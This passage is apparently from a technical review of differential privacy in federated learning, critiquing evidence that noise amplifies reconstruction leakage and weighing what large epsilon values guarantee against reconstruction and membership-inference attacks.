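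The noise multipliers of 3, 5 and 7 match those in the accuracy table above, and the values of ε, from 3.3 down to 1.2, appear to cover the whole run. In the first 20 rounds, reconstructions sometimes had a lower error with stronger noise than with none. Yue and colleagues conclude that differential privacy can amplify leakage. They support this with a theorem, but it gives only an upper limit on the reconstruction error, and lowering that limit doesn't prove that the error itself falls.

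The error scores are also a weak measure of leakage here. In tests with three kinds of starting parameters, the attack's error after ten rounds (the square root of the MSE) was as low as 0.247 for digits and 0.323 for clothing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey image would score about 0.31 for digits and 0.35 for clothing. On the same scale, an attacker who always submitted the average of all MNIST digits would score about 0.26 for digits, almost as well as the attack. Noise may have lowered the error just by making the generated images blander.

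The recognisable shapes in the published examples may also be due in large part to the pretrained generator. If the client computed ε = 1.2 correctly, an attacker who must pick the private image from ten equally likely candidates will succeed at most 33% of the time, however many harmful updates it sends.

### What a large ε is worth

Developers often choose ε well above 1 to preserve accuracy. Xu and Zhang's 2024 article calls ε = 10 a reasonable guarantee for machine learning and ε = 1 a strong one. It adds that audits suggest models are more private than the worst-case bound implies. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) tested ε values from 100 to 2,000.

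In You and colleagues' tests, even very weak noise (0.002) defeated all five older attacks, including two that recover almost perfect copies when there is no protection. The pictures the attacks produced were about as similar to the originals as random noise was, or less. Testing only these attacks could suggest that the defence works, but You and colleagues designed an attack for this kind of noise that undermines that conclusion.

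The upper bound on reconstruction gives a firmer reason to expect some protection. For Gaussian noise with ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing a record ends with a chance of at most about one in four million. Even at ε = 100, the bound can rule out reconstructing a detailed photograph if the initial chance is far below one in 10²⁶, but it can't rule out reconstructing a fact that is easy to guess.

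Membership inference is much harder to rule out. At ε = 10, the same noise allows an attacker to identify up to 14% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues identified 8.4% on unprotected CIFAR-10 models, so the guarantee would not rule out even that leak. At ε = 100, the limit is practically 100%. Private training at these values may well leak less than these limits, but the evidence for that has to come from the attacks people have tried rather than from the guarantee.
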